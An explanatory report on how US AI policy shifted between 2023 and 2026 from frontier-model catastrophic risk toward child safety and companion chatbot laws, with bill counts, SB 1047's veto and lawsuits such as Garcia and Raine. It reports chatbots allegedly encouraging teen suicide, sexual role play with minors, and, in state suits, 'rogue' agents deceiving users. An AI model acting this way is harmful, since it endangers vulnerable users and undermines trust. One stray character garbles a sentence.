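# The shift in AI policy from catastrophic risk to child safety and companion chatbots, 2023–2026

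## What was AI policy about in 2023, and what is said to have changed?

AI policy is the set of laws, executive orders and international agreements that governments use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. In the United States it became a prominent political subject in 2023, soon after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of that year's debate concerned catastrophic risk, the possibility that the most powerful AI systems would help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or would escape human control. From 2024 lawmakers gave much of their attention to other harms, such as chatbots that act as friends or lovers to teenagers, suicides linked to chatbots, and fake sexual images of real people. How the two concerns relate is open to dispute, especially whether the newer one has helped rules on catastrophic risk become law,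 hindered them or had no effect.

### The debate of 2023

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a subcommittee of the US Senate that governments should regulate companies like his. He suggested licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities", according to the official record (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Licensing would require a company to get a regulator's permission before developing or releasing such a model. His written testimony was slightly softer, proposing "licensing or registration" (Altman, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, 2023). Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. The law firm Pillsbury lists Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, three Democrats and a Republican, among the senators who supported a federal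 agency for AI.

At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, instead asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Opponents of California's bill on powerful models made the same argument the following year. It is a much weaker objection to a law on chatbots for children, because such a law regulates a particular use.

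Two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that on 8 September the two senators who led the subcommittee, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, announced a plan for a bill. The plan's first item was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body.

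None of this was binding, but President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), signed on 30 October, imposed some binding requirements. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defence, to have the Commerce Department collect reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as large, broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output), and the results of tests in which people deliberately looked for dangerous behaviour. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement covered any model trained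 with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

In the same week, the British government brought together 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) acknowledges that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments promised to study the risks together and meet again in 2024, but they imposed no legal duties on companies.

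Child safety was already a smaller part of this debate. Durbin opened his remarks at the May hearing with four bills on online child abuse, which the full committee had passed the week before without a dissenting vote. Blumenthal presented AI as a chance to avoid repeating Congress's failure to protect children on social media. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, told the senators about a language model that seemed to have played a part in a person's suicide. He also described a system, open to millions of children, that had advised someone posing as a girl of 13 on deceiving her parents so that she could travel with a man of 31. Altman's written testimony has a section on children's safety. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists "Protect Consumers and Kids" as the last of the Blumenthal–Hawley plan's five parts, and the legal news site JD Supra reported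 that the senators wanted strict limits on generative AI involving children. Because child safety appeared from the start in the same documents as licensing, a claim that AI policy moved to child safety can only be about its share of attention.

### California's SB 1047

With no bill moving in Congress, the effort to turn the concerns of 2023 into law shifted to California. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. "Let's not wait for something bad to happen," he said, as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

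The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), adopted Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations and added that a "covered model" had to cost more than $100 million to train. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if done by a person; and other harms as grave. Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write and publish a safety protocol. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor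 would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. If a violation caused injury or damage or put the public in imminent danger, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation, which is about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest covered model.

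A bill in an American state normally goes through committees and then a vote in each of two chambers, which must agree on an identical text. The governor can sign or veto it, and the legislature can override a veto, usually only with a large majority. The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in May 2024. Wiener amended it heavily in August after criticism from industry, and the Assembly passed the new version 48 to 16. The Senate then had to vote again, and approved it 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. An override required two-thirds of each chamber, which meant 54 of the Assembly's 80 members. The bill had won 48 votes there, and the deadline passed without an override.

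In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where a system was used and whether it handled critical decisions or sensitive data, which is close to what IBM had told the Senate. But he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He thought a California-only law might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. He announced the same day that he had enlisted leading figures in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

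A veto message is a public justification and may leave out part of the motive. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reported "staunch resistance" to the bill in Silicon Valley, including from OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked for licences sixteen months earlier. The state's chamber of commerce thanked the governor and said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as its global hub (CalChamber, 2024). It is hard to tell from outside how much the veto was due to this pressure and how much to the bill's drafting, since both were reasons for it.

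Present harms were also part of the debate. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who opposed the bill, urged narrower measures instead, such as one against deepfake pornography. Newsom pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous thirty days. His veto message mentions deepfakes, elections, privacy, infrastructure and jobs, but not children. This best-known frontier bill failed before companion chatbots were competing seriously for attention, so competition from child safety may not explain why a later frontier bill failed in a year full of child safety bills.

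### Terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so several state laws go by the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The state laws that followed SB 1047 define *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some bills set the number of deaths at 100. A *frontier safety law* requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents or undergo audits.

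A *companion chatbot* is an AI system that sustains a human-like relationship with a user over time. The exact wording differs from law to law, and it can determine whether a law covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which can act as a friend without being sold as one. *Chatbot law* is a broader term for any law on how conversational AI may treat its users, especially minors. Such a law may require the operator to disclose that the user is talking to a machine, have a protocol for users who mention suicide, keep sexual content from minors, or check ages. *Age assurance* covers every method of checking ages, from an identity document to an estimate based on a face or on behaviour. Some bills require a *child protection plan*, a published document in which the provider explains how it assesses and reduces risks to minors. A *combined bill* includes duties on both catastrophic risk and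 child safety.

A *deepfake* is a synthetic image, video or voice that passes for a real person. Blumenthal opened the May 2023 hearing with one, a clone of his own voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. California's definition covers only depictions made without the person's consent, so it would exclude that example.

*Preemption* is the overriding of state law by federal law. The US Constitution gives valid federal law priority, so Congress can override state AI laws, and SB 1047 had a clause acknowledging this. A *carve-out* is a class of state laws that Congress exempts from preemption. If a federal statute voided state AI laws except those on child safety, a state's chatbot law would survive but its frontier safety law would not.

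### Three readings of what followed

People give two accounts of what happened to AI policy after 2023, and often conflate them. In the first account, governments lost interest in regulating AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a year in which safety was the top concern for many policymakers and developers, followed by a turn towards investment, adoption and fear of overregulation. In the second account, lawmakers remained as keen to regulate as before, but now to protect children. Both could be true, since the first is largely about the White House and international summits and the second is about legislatures.

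Either story may describe a change in how politicians talk about AI or a change in what their laws require, and one can change without the other. At Bletchley, governments discussed catastrophic risk but required nothing. Biden's order covered workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, while its reporting duty applied to the developers of a few very large models. No American state had a frontier safety law by the end of 2024, so the 2023 high point appears in speeches but hardly at all in statutes. A sponsor may also present a frontier bill as protection for families without changing what it requires. The text of a law (whom it binds, against which harm, and with what penalty) is therefore better evidence than the press release.

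One reading, called *persistence* here, is that the push to regulate AI companies continued after the veto but moved to a new subject. On this reading, legislators who had learned to write rules for AI developers took up chatbots because the issue had identifiable victims and fewer opponents. If this is right, the same sponsors and advocacy groups should have backed both frontier-model and chatbot bills, and provisions from one kind of bill, such as requirements for published plans and incident reports, should reappear in the other. A legislature that has passed a chatbot law should also find it easier to pass a frontier law afterwards. It would count heavily against persistence if the chatbot laws came from people in child welfare and consumer protection who had never shown any interest in frontier models.

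*Displacement* is the claim that child safety used up time and political capital that frontier rules needed. Committees have only so many days, staff can negotiate only so many texts, and a governor may be willing to anger the same industry only so often in a session. If the claim is right, frontier bills should stall or shrink in the sessions in which child safety bills advance, and do better where there is no such competition. There should also be evidence of bargaining, such as a sponsor who drops one bill to save the other, or a company that accepts rules on minors to escape rules on models. A rise in one kind of bill and a fall in the other is not enough to show displacement, because action on one risk must have reduced action on another that would otherwise have happened. After SB 1047, nobody can assume that a frontier bill would have become law without that competition.

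Another possibility is that the two kinds of law are largely unrelated. On this *separate tracks* reading, chatbot laws follow deaths, lawsuits and parents' testimony, while frontier laws follow new capabilities, security incidents and specialists' warnings. Each kind of law should then advance soon after its own events and hardly at all after the other's. The two should mostly have different sponsors, committees and lobbyists, and a state's passing one should do little to predict whether it will pass the other.

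Some evidence will fit more than one of these explanations. In 2025, for example, Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on frontier models and SB 243 on companion chatbots in the same season. That counts somewhat against displacement, but it is consistent with both persistence and separate tracks. Telling those two apart requires knowing who wrote the bills, who paid for the campaigns and what the parties traded. The answer may also differ between legislatures. A state legislature that handles hundreds of bills a year has room for both subjects, but few bills of any kind become law in Congress, so competition for a place on its agenda is much stronger.

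## Did lawmakers' attention really move?

In 2025 two American states, California and New York, enacted laws on companion chatbots, and the same two enacted frontier safety laws. Brennen (2026), who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, counted 14 new state laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026 in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. He found only Illinois close to enacting a frontier safety law. His figures are the best single test of the shift because they cover both kinds of law. Lawmakers clearly gave chatbots a great deal of new attention, but there is much less sign that they took it away from frontier models, since frontier laws continued at one or two a year.

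### The counts from 2023 to 2026

Only totals are available for 2023. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a page from a firm that tracks state bills, lists fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025, but does not separate chatbot bills from those on frontier models. The frontier debate of 2023 took place mostly in Washington and at Bletchley, so a count of state bills would miss most of it. The number of bills on each topic in 2024 is also unclear, but no governor signed a chatbot bill that year, and SB 1047 was vetoed.

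The figures for 2025 are better. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), published by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit that follows technology law, sorts 210 bills from 42 states by subject. Chatbots made up 3.8 per cent of the entries and frontier or foundation models 2.9 per cent. Another 5.4 per cent fell under "AI safety", a heading for bills on safety testing, published safety protocols and whistleblowers, which frontier bills also typically cover. Whether chatbots were already ahead in 2025 therefore depends on whether the "AI safety" entries are counted with the frontier ones. Some bills must appear under more than one heading, because the smallest slice of the chart is 0.4 per cent, less than one bill in 210. The percentages therefore can't be multiplied by 210 to get numbers of bills.

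Seven of the chatbot bills FPF tracked passed at least one chamber in 2025, and five states ended the year with new chatbot laws: California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah. Among frontier AI bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law, while similar bills in Rhode Island, Michigan and Illinois did not.

The number of chatbot bills then rose steeply. Early in 2026, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reported more than 60 in 30 states in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*. In February the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, counted 78 in 27 states, which the law firm Baker Botts repeated in *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026). FPF had counted 98 in 34 states by May, and its latest total is nearly 126 in 37. The August edition of Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) has 27 entries for state bills that had passed at least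 one chamber during the year, 11 of them signed. The number signed rose to at least 13 after California's governor signed another chatbot law in September and New York's signed one in October, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

A comparable public tally of frontier bills is hard to find. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan named eight, in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, but wrote that at least a dozen states were considering rules for frontier models, so eight is a minimum. Illinois's SB 315, which was not among the eight, became law. Three states had frontier laws by October, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

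| Year | Chatbot bills | Passed a chamber | Became law | Frontier bills | Passed a chamber | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | no separate count | no separate count | no separate count | no separate count | no separate count | 0 |
| 2024 | no separate count | no separate count | 0 | no separate count | at least 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 3.8% of FPF's entries | at least 7 | 5 | 2.9% of FPF's entries | at least 2 | 2 |
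| 2026 | nearly 126 | at least 27 | at least 13 | at least 9 | at least 2 | 1 |

The 2026 frontier figures include bills carried over from 2025 but exclude an amendment that brought New York's law close to California's. The two frontier bills that passed a chamber in 2026 were the Illinois bill and a combined Tennessee bill, which passed the state House but never became law.

By August, two chatbot bills had passed a Senate committee and a third, the KIDS Act, had passed the House, but none had become law.

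*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states with companion chatbot laws on 1 September, ten of which had none before 2026. Of the twelve, only California and New York also have a frontier safety law. Illinois, the third state with a frontier law, is not on the list, and its companion chatbot bill failed in the session that produced SB 315. This fits the separate-tracks reading fairly well, since most states that took up chatbots had no record on frontier models. But three frontier laws are too few to support a correlation, and California and New York legislate on nearly every aspect of technology.

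Algorithmic discrimination is more likely than catastrophic risk to have lost lawmakers' attention as chatbots gained it. Bills on automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending made up 11.7 per cent of FPF's entries in 2025, four times the share for frontier AI. Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, found that all of the dozens of comprehensive bills on the subject failed that year. In 2026 Colorado cut back the broad law it had passed in 2024. Chatbots may have had nothing to do with the retreat, which Brennen and colleagues attribute partly to the Trump administration's hostility to diversity programmes.

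### Why the totals differ

Accurate trackers can differ by a factor of five because they include different bills. For 2025, FPF counts 210 AI bills, MultiState counts 1,200, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counts 1,033. FPF leaves out bills that mention AI only in passing, update criminal law or deal with subjects such as elections and schools, because its readers want to know what companies may have to do. The conference's categories, which Gluck and colleagues reproduce in a supplement, include neither chatbots nor frontier models, so its list doesn't help compare attention to the two. The law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers only five states and lists the RAISE Act and its amendment as two enacted laws.

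The count depends as much on how a chatbot is defined. FPF's tracker includes bills that explicitly define or target general, companion or mental health chatbots. This is why it counts five laws for 2025 and Brennen counts two. For example, it includes Utah's law on mental health chatbots and Maine's law, which requires only that businesses disclose when a customer is talking to a machine. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) covers only companion chatbots, and its definition also requires that the system remember earlier conversations.

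Duplicates are a further problem. Legislators often file the same text in both chambers, and trackers count these pairs inconsistently. FPF's August table puts California's pair, SB 1119 and AB 2023, in one row but gives Washington's pair two. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker run by Public Citizen, a consumer group that also offers states a model bill, gives California's pair two rows and Washington's one. Legislators also merge bills, so a bill listed as inactive may have passed under another number. Nebraska's legislators folded LB 1185 into LB 525, and a Hawaiian bill that FPF lists as inactive was, according to Public Citizen, merged into the one that passed.

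An amendment can also replace a bill's contents while keeping its number. Tennessee's SB 1493 would originally have made it a felony to knowingly train an AI system to encourage suicide, among other things. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a summary by Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, wrongly describes the felony as enacted. The state research commission, TACIR, explains in its *Research Plan* (2026) that legislators turned SB 1493 and another chatbot bill into requests for the commission to study the subject. Both bills became law in that form, without regulating chatbots.

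Even "enacted" has more than one meaning. In October 2025, FPF counted bills as enacted if they had passed both chambers, whether or not they had been signed. It reported five enacted chatbot bills, including California's AB 1064, which Newsom then vetoed. FPF's later tracker also lists five for 2025, but it replaces AB 1064 with New Hampshire's law, which was missing from the first list.

Dates cause smaller discrepancies. The headline total in FPF's tracker was 98 bills both in the copy that Student Privacy Compass (2026) carried in May and in the August edition, although the number of enacted entries doubled from eight to 16. Five of those 16 were laws from 2025. In June, MultiState counted twelve states that had enacted companion chatbot laws "in 2026", but it named only eleven, including California and New York, whose first such laws date from 2025. It is safest to say that in mid-2026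 about a dozen states had a companion chatbot law in force or due to take effect.

Bills that cover both frontier AI and child safety are the hardest to count. Four of the eight frontier bills that Botero and Zweifel-Keegan named, from Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, would also have required a child protection plan, and Public Citizen lists all four as child safety bills. Adding the two lists together counts these bills twice, while treating them only as child safety bills cuts the frontier total from eight to four.

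### Share and level

Suppose, as an invented example, that legislators file 100 AI bills in one year, including four on frontier models and two on chatbots. Two years later they file 600, including 12 on frontier models and 90 on chatbots. The number of frontier bills has tripled, but their share of all AI bills has halved, from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. The share of chatbot bills has risen from 2 per cent to 15 per cent. An observer could truthfully report that interest in frontier models had risen, based on the number of bills, or fallen, based on their share.

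The number of bills, or level, shows whether frontier developers face more proposed rules than before. The share shows what the typical AI bill is about, and it probably determines what a reporter or lobbyist who follows the whole field will notice. Displacement is a claim about the level, so a falling share is evidence for it only if bills compete for something scarce. They do compete for committee time, but filing a bill takes little effort, and a hundred chatbot bills do not prevent anyone from filing a frontier bill.

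The number of state AI bills grew more than sixfold between 2023 and 2025, according to MultiState, so a subject needed more than six times as many bills to keep the same share. Engine reports more than 1,500 state AI bills for 2026, and the chatbot bills that FPF counted make up about 8 per cent of that total. The share a year earlier was 3.8 per cent, but of a much narrower set of bills, so the true increase must be larger.

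According to NYU's figures, states enacted 159 AI laws in 2025. Two covered companion chatbots and two covered frontier models, a little over 1 per cent each. In 2026, states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, and 14 of them, or 13 per cent, covered chatbots. With Illinois added, frontier safety laws were still close to 1 per cent, and the number of states with such a law had risen from none before 2025 to two that year and three in 2026. One more law could roughly double that share, so the trend is fragile, but it is not the pattern one would expect if frontier lawmaking had collapsed.

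### What the counts leave out

A count of chatbot laws gives Maine's disclosure rule the same weight as New York's law of October 2026, which bans a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour towards minors. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026), citing MultiState, reports that 81 per cent of the AI laws enacted in 2025 placed no mandate on private AI companies. A rise in the number of laws may therefore mean little to the companies, and one strict law may matter more than ten weak ones. Counts can also miss provisions in broader laws. Connecticut's legislators adopted protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers as part of such a law, and most tallies of frontier laws leave it out.

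The totals also don't measure enforcement. Of the twelve states that Tobey and colleagues list, nine have laws that don't take effect until 2027, so it is too early to know how strictly they will be enforced.

The number of bills on a subject is also a poor guide to how easily they pass. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* notes that on average fewer than 15 per cent of state bills become law. Roughly one in ten 2026 chatbot bills had become law by the end of October, and counting duplicate bills makes that rate look lower than it is. Legislators passed many chatbot laws mainly because they filed so many chatbot bills. There are too few frontier bills to calculate a meaningful passage rate.

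Bill trackers cannot show whether more frontier bills would have passed in a year without chatbot bills. Michigan's frontier bill, HB 4668, was still at an early stage in June 2026, while the state Senate had already passed a chatbot bill, SB 760. This could mean that the chatbot bill displaced the frontier bill, or only that the frontier bill lacked votes.

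## Why did chatbots used by children become the focus?

The steep rise in chatbot bills in 2026 came after a year in which families sued chatbot companies, reporters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, and bereaved parents testified to the Senate. Gary Marcus had told the May 2023 hearing about a suicide. That September, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the company's chatbots, according to a later letter from his office. Neither warning led to a law. By late 2025, lawmakers also had the names of victims, court files, and parents willing to speak in public.

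### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months on Character.AI, an app where people talk with invented characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. She alleged that the characters drew her son into sexual role play, that some of them claimed to be licensed therapists, and that the app had no way to alert an adult when he wrote about suicide.

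The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, and Judge Anne Conway ruled on 21 May 2025. She let the claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability go forward, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025), but dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet. Her order made no finding about what caused the death, because an American judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

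The defendants had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to a report carried by the Free Speech Center. She let Character Technologies invoke its users' right to receive that output. She also treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to the order quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. One alleged defect was the lack of an age check.

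Whether a chatbot counts as a product affects how much a family has to prove. A negligence claim requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, a maker can owe damages for a dangerous defect even if it took reasonable care. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that courts have usually regarded software as a service, which strict liability does not cover.

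Eric Goldman, a law professor, called the ruling extremely dangerous for the AI industry in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argued that words strung together are speech by definition, and that nobody can describe a defect in a chatbot without describing what it tells people. He also warned that companies that let others build on their language models could become liable for what those others build, which would affect most frontier developers. FIRE, a free speech group, complained in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge's First Amendment analysis was cursory. Goldman's objection about defects is strong when a family sues over particular messages, but weaker when the公 complaint is a missing age check, which is a defect whatever the characters write.

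Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and, according to ABC 17 News, with the plaintiffs in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not public at the time. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The best-known chatbot case therefore ended without a verdict on whether the app caused the death. No higher court reviewed the ruling on speech, which does not bind other courts.

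### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Goldman had predicted that the ruling would encourage more lawsuits. On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described it as the first suit of its kind against the company. Adam had used ChatGPT, a general assistant, and his father said the family had thought it was a study tool. The case extended the issue from companion apps to chatbots that many people use for work and school.

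The Raines alleged that ChatGPT isolated their son Adam from his family and encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months. OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages as self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025). In its reply that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can refer a user to a helpline and still carry on a harmful conversation, as Adam's father told senators ChatGPT had done.

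More families sued OpenAI. In February 2026, a California court brought together twelve cases against the company (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In December there were 33 coordinated suits (San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families would lose their strict liability claims but could still argue negligence.

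Most of the early lawsuits did not involve children. A court motion described eight of the twelve consolidated ChatGPT cases, and only two of those eight involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Three of the five people whose families brought wrongful death claims were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. Matthew Raine told the Senate that he would not want a chatbot to speak to a 20-year-old the way it spoke to his son. Lawmakers could have used the same lawsuits to argue for protecting all users, so their focus on minors was a political choice.

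State attorneys general, who can sue companies under consumer protection law, joined in 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight suits mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, especially to parents, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. The states also cite "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users, and Iowa's suit has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The suits therefore combine concerns about child safety and rogue AI, but the eight states share the same lawyers and much of the same text, so this is weak evidence that eight offices independently connected the two.

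### Meta's rules and the Senate hearing

In April 2025 Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta about press allegations that its chatbots held sexual conversations with minors. Blackburn later quoted a Meta spokesman as calling the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". On 14 August Reuters reporter Horwitz revealed an internal Meta document that allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the Reuters report republished by Global News. Meta confirmed the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

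The document shows what Meta permitted, though not how often such conversations took place. Meta's policy could be established without a trial, unlike the allegations in the lawsuits. Hawley (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg the next day and ordered him to preserve records for a congressional investigation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry in September. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested companion chatbots for safety and how they limited harm to minors. Such orders let the agency study an industry without pursuing a particular enforcement case (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The companies had 45 days to respond, according to PPC Land. The FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said protecting children online was a top priority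 for the agency under Trump, and that it also wanted the United States to remain a world leader in AI. The administration had rescinded Biden's reporting rules for powerful models, but its objection to regulating AI companies evidently did not extend to every question about children.

Five days after the inquiry became public, three parents testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Megan Garcia said Character Technologies had withheld her son's last messages, calling them trade secrets. A Texas mother, speaking publicly for the first time, under the name Jane Doe, said her teenage son had begun to harm himself while using Character.AI and was now in residential care. She said the company had forced her into private arbitration, citing terms that capped its liability at $100. Matthew Raine accused OpenAI of compressing months of safety tests into one week for the model his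 son used. Hawley had invited company representatives, including Zuckerberg, but none appeared, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

Some of the parents' requests resembled the frontier proposals of 2023 and 2024. Doe wanted safety testing and certification by an outside body before AI products reach children, and Raine complained about hurried testing, as advocates of frontier rules also did. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported growing common ground between campaigners for children's online safety and people working on AI safety. The senators' main response, the GUARD Act sponsored by Hawley and Blumenthal, was narrower. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

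### Why these cases moved lawmakers

At the hearing, Richard Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that child safety online united the committee's most conservative and most liberal members because "real people" had told them about "their family tragedies". When the Judiciary Committee later approved the GUARD Act unanimously, Fox News attributed the vote to the families' testimony. Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children* (2025) likewise makes the case for action largely through what the parents said. Politicians have reason to credit grieving families, but the timing supports their explanation, since Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill after the hearing.

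Nobody could testify in the same way about a catastrophe that had not happened. The 2023 extinction statement had eminent signatories, but it was a forecast, and opponents could answer it with another forecast. Meta tried a similar reply in April 2025, when it called the danger of chatbots to children hypothetical, but its own document undermined that reply four months later.

The cases also involved an identifiable product and a body of law that already applied to products. Blumenthal compared AI to a toaster or a car, and told the parents that a driver is not to blame for a crash if the brakes were defective. Durbin, a former trial lawyer, said he was preparing the AI LEAD Act, which would let people harmed by AI systems sue the companies in federal court. He argued that giving victims "a day in court" was the quickest way to change companies' conduct. Courts can apply liability law only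 after someone has been hurt, which would be too late for a catastrophe. A frontier safety law therefore has to impose duties before there is any victim, and its supporters have to persuade legislators that those duties are worth the burden.

Age limits were familiar too. Blackburn listed things the law already keeps from children, such as alcohol, tobacco, firearms and strip clubs, and asked for the same limits online. A rule for minors also avoids much of the argument about whether adults should be free to use chatbots as they please. That may help explain why bills focused on children even though many of the people in the lawsuits were adults.

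Social media was a precedent, and the failure to regulate it left a sense of guilt. Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association, reminded the senators that he had warned the full committee about social media in 2023 and had seen little federal action since. Senator Richard Blumenthal says in his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved* that social media showed companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. Lawyers could also reuse legal theories from social media cases. In November 2025 a Los Angeles judge sent to trial claims that social media companies had designed their platforms to addict young people (Bloomberg Law, *Social Media Giants Must Stand Trial on Addiction Claims*, 2025). According to Bernard and Hendrix, many of the arguments that states made against Meta reappeared in their suits against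 OpenAI.

The precedent also shows the limits of bipartisan agreement. Sympathy for families had helped the Kids Online Safety Act pass the Senate by 91 votes to 3. The bill, which would give social media platforms a legal duty of care towards minors, then stalled in the House, and Blumenthal blamed the technology companies.

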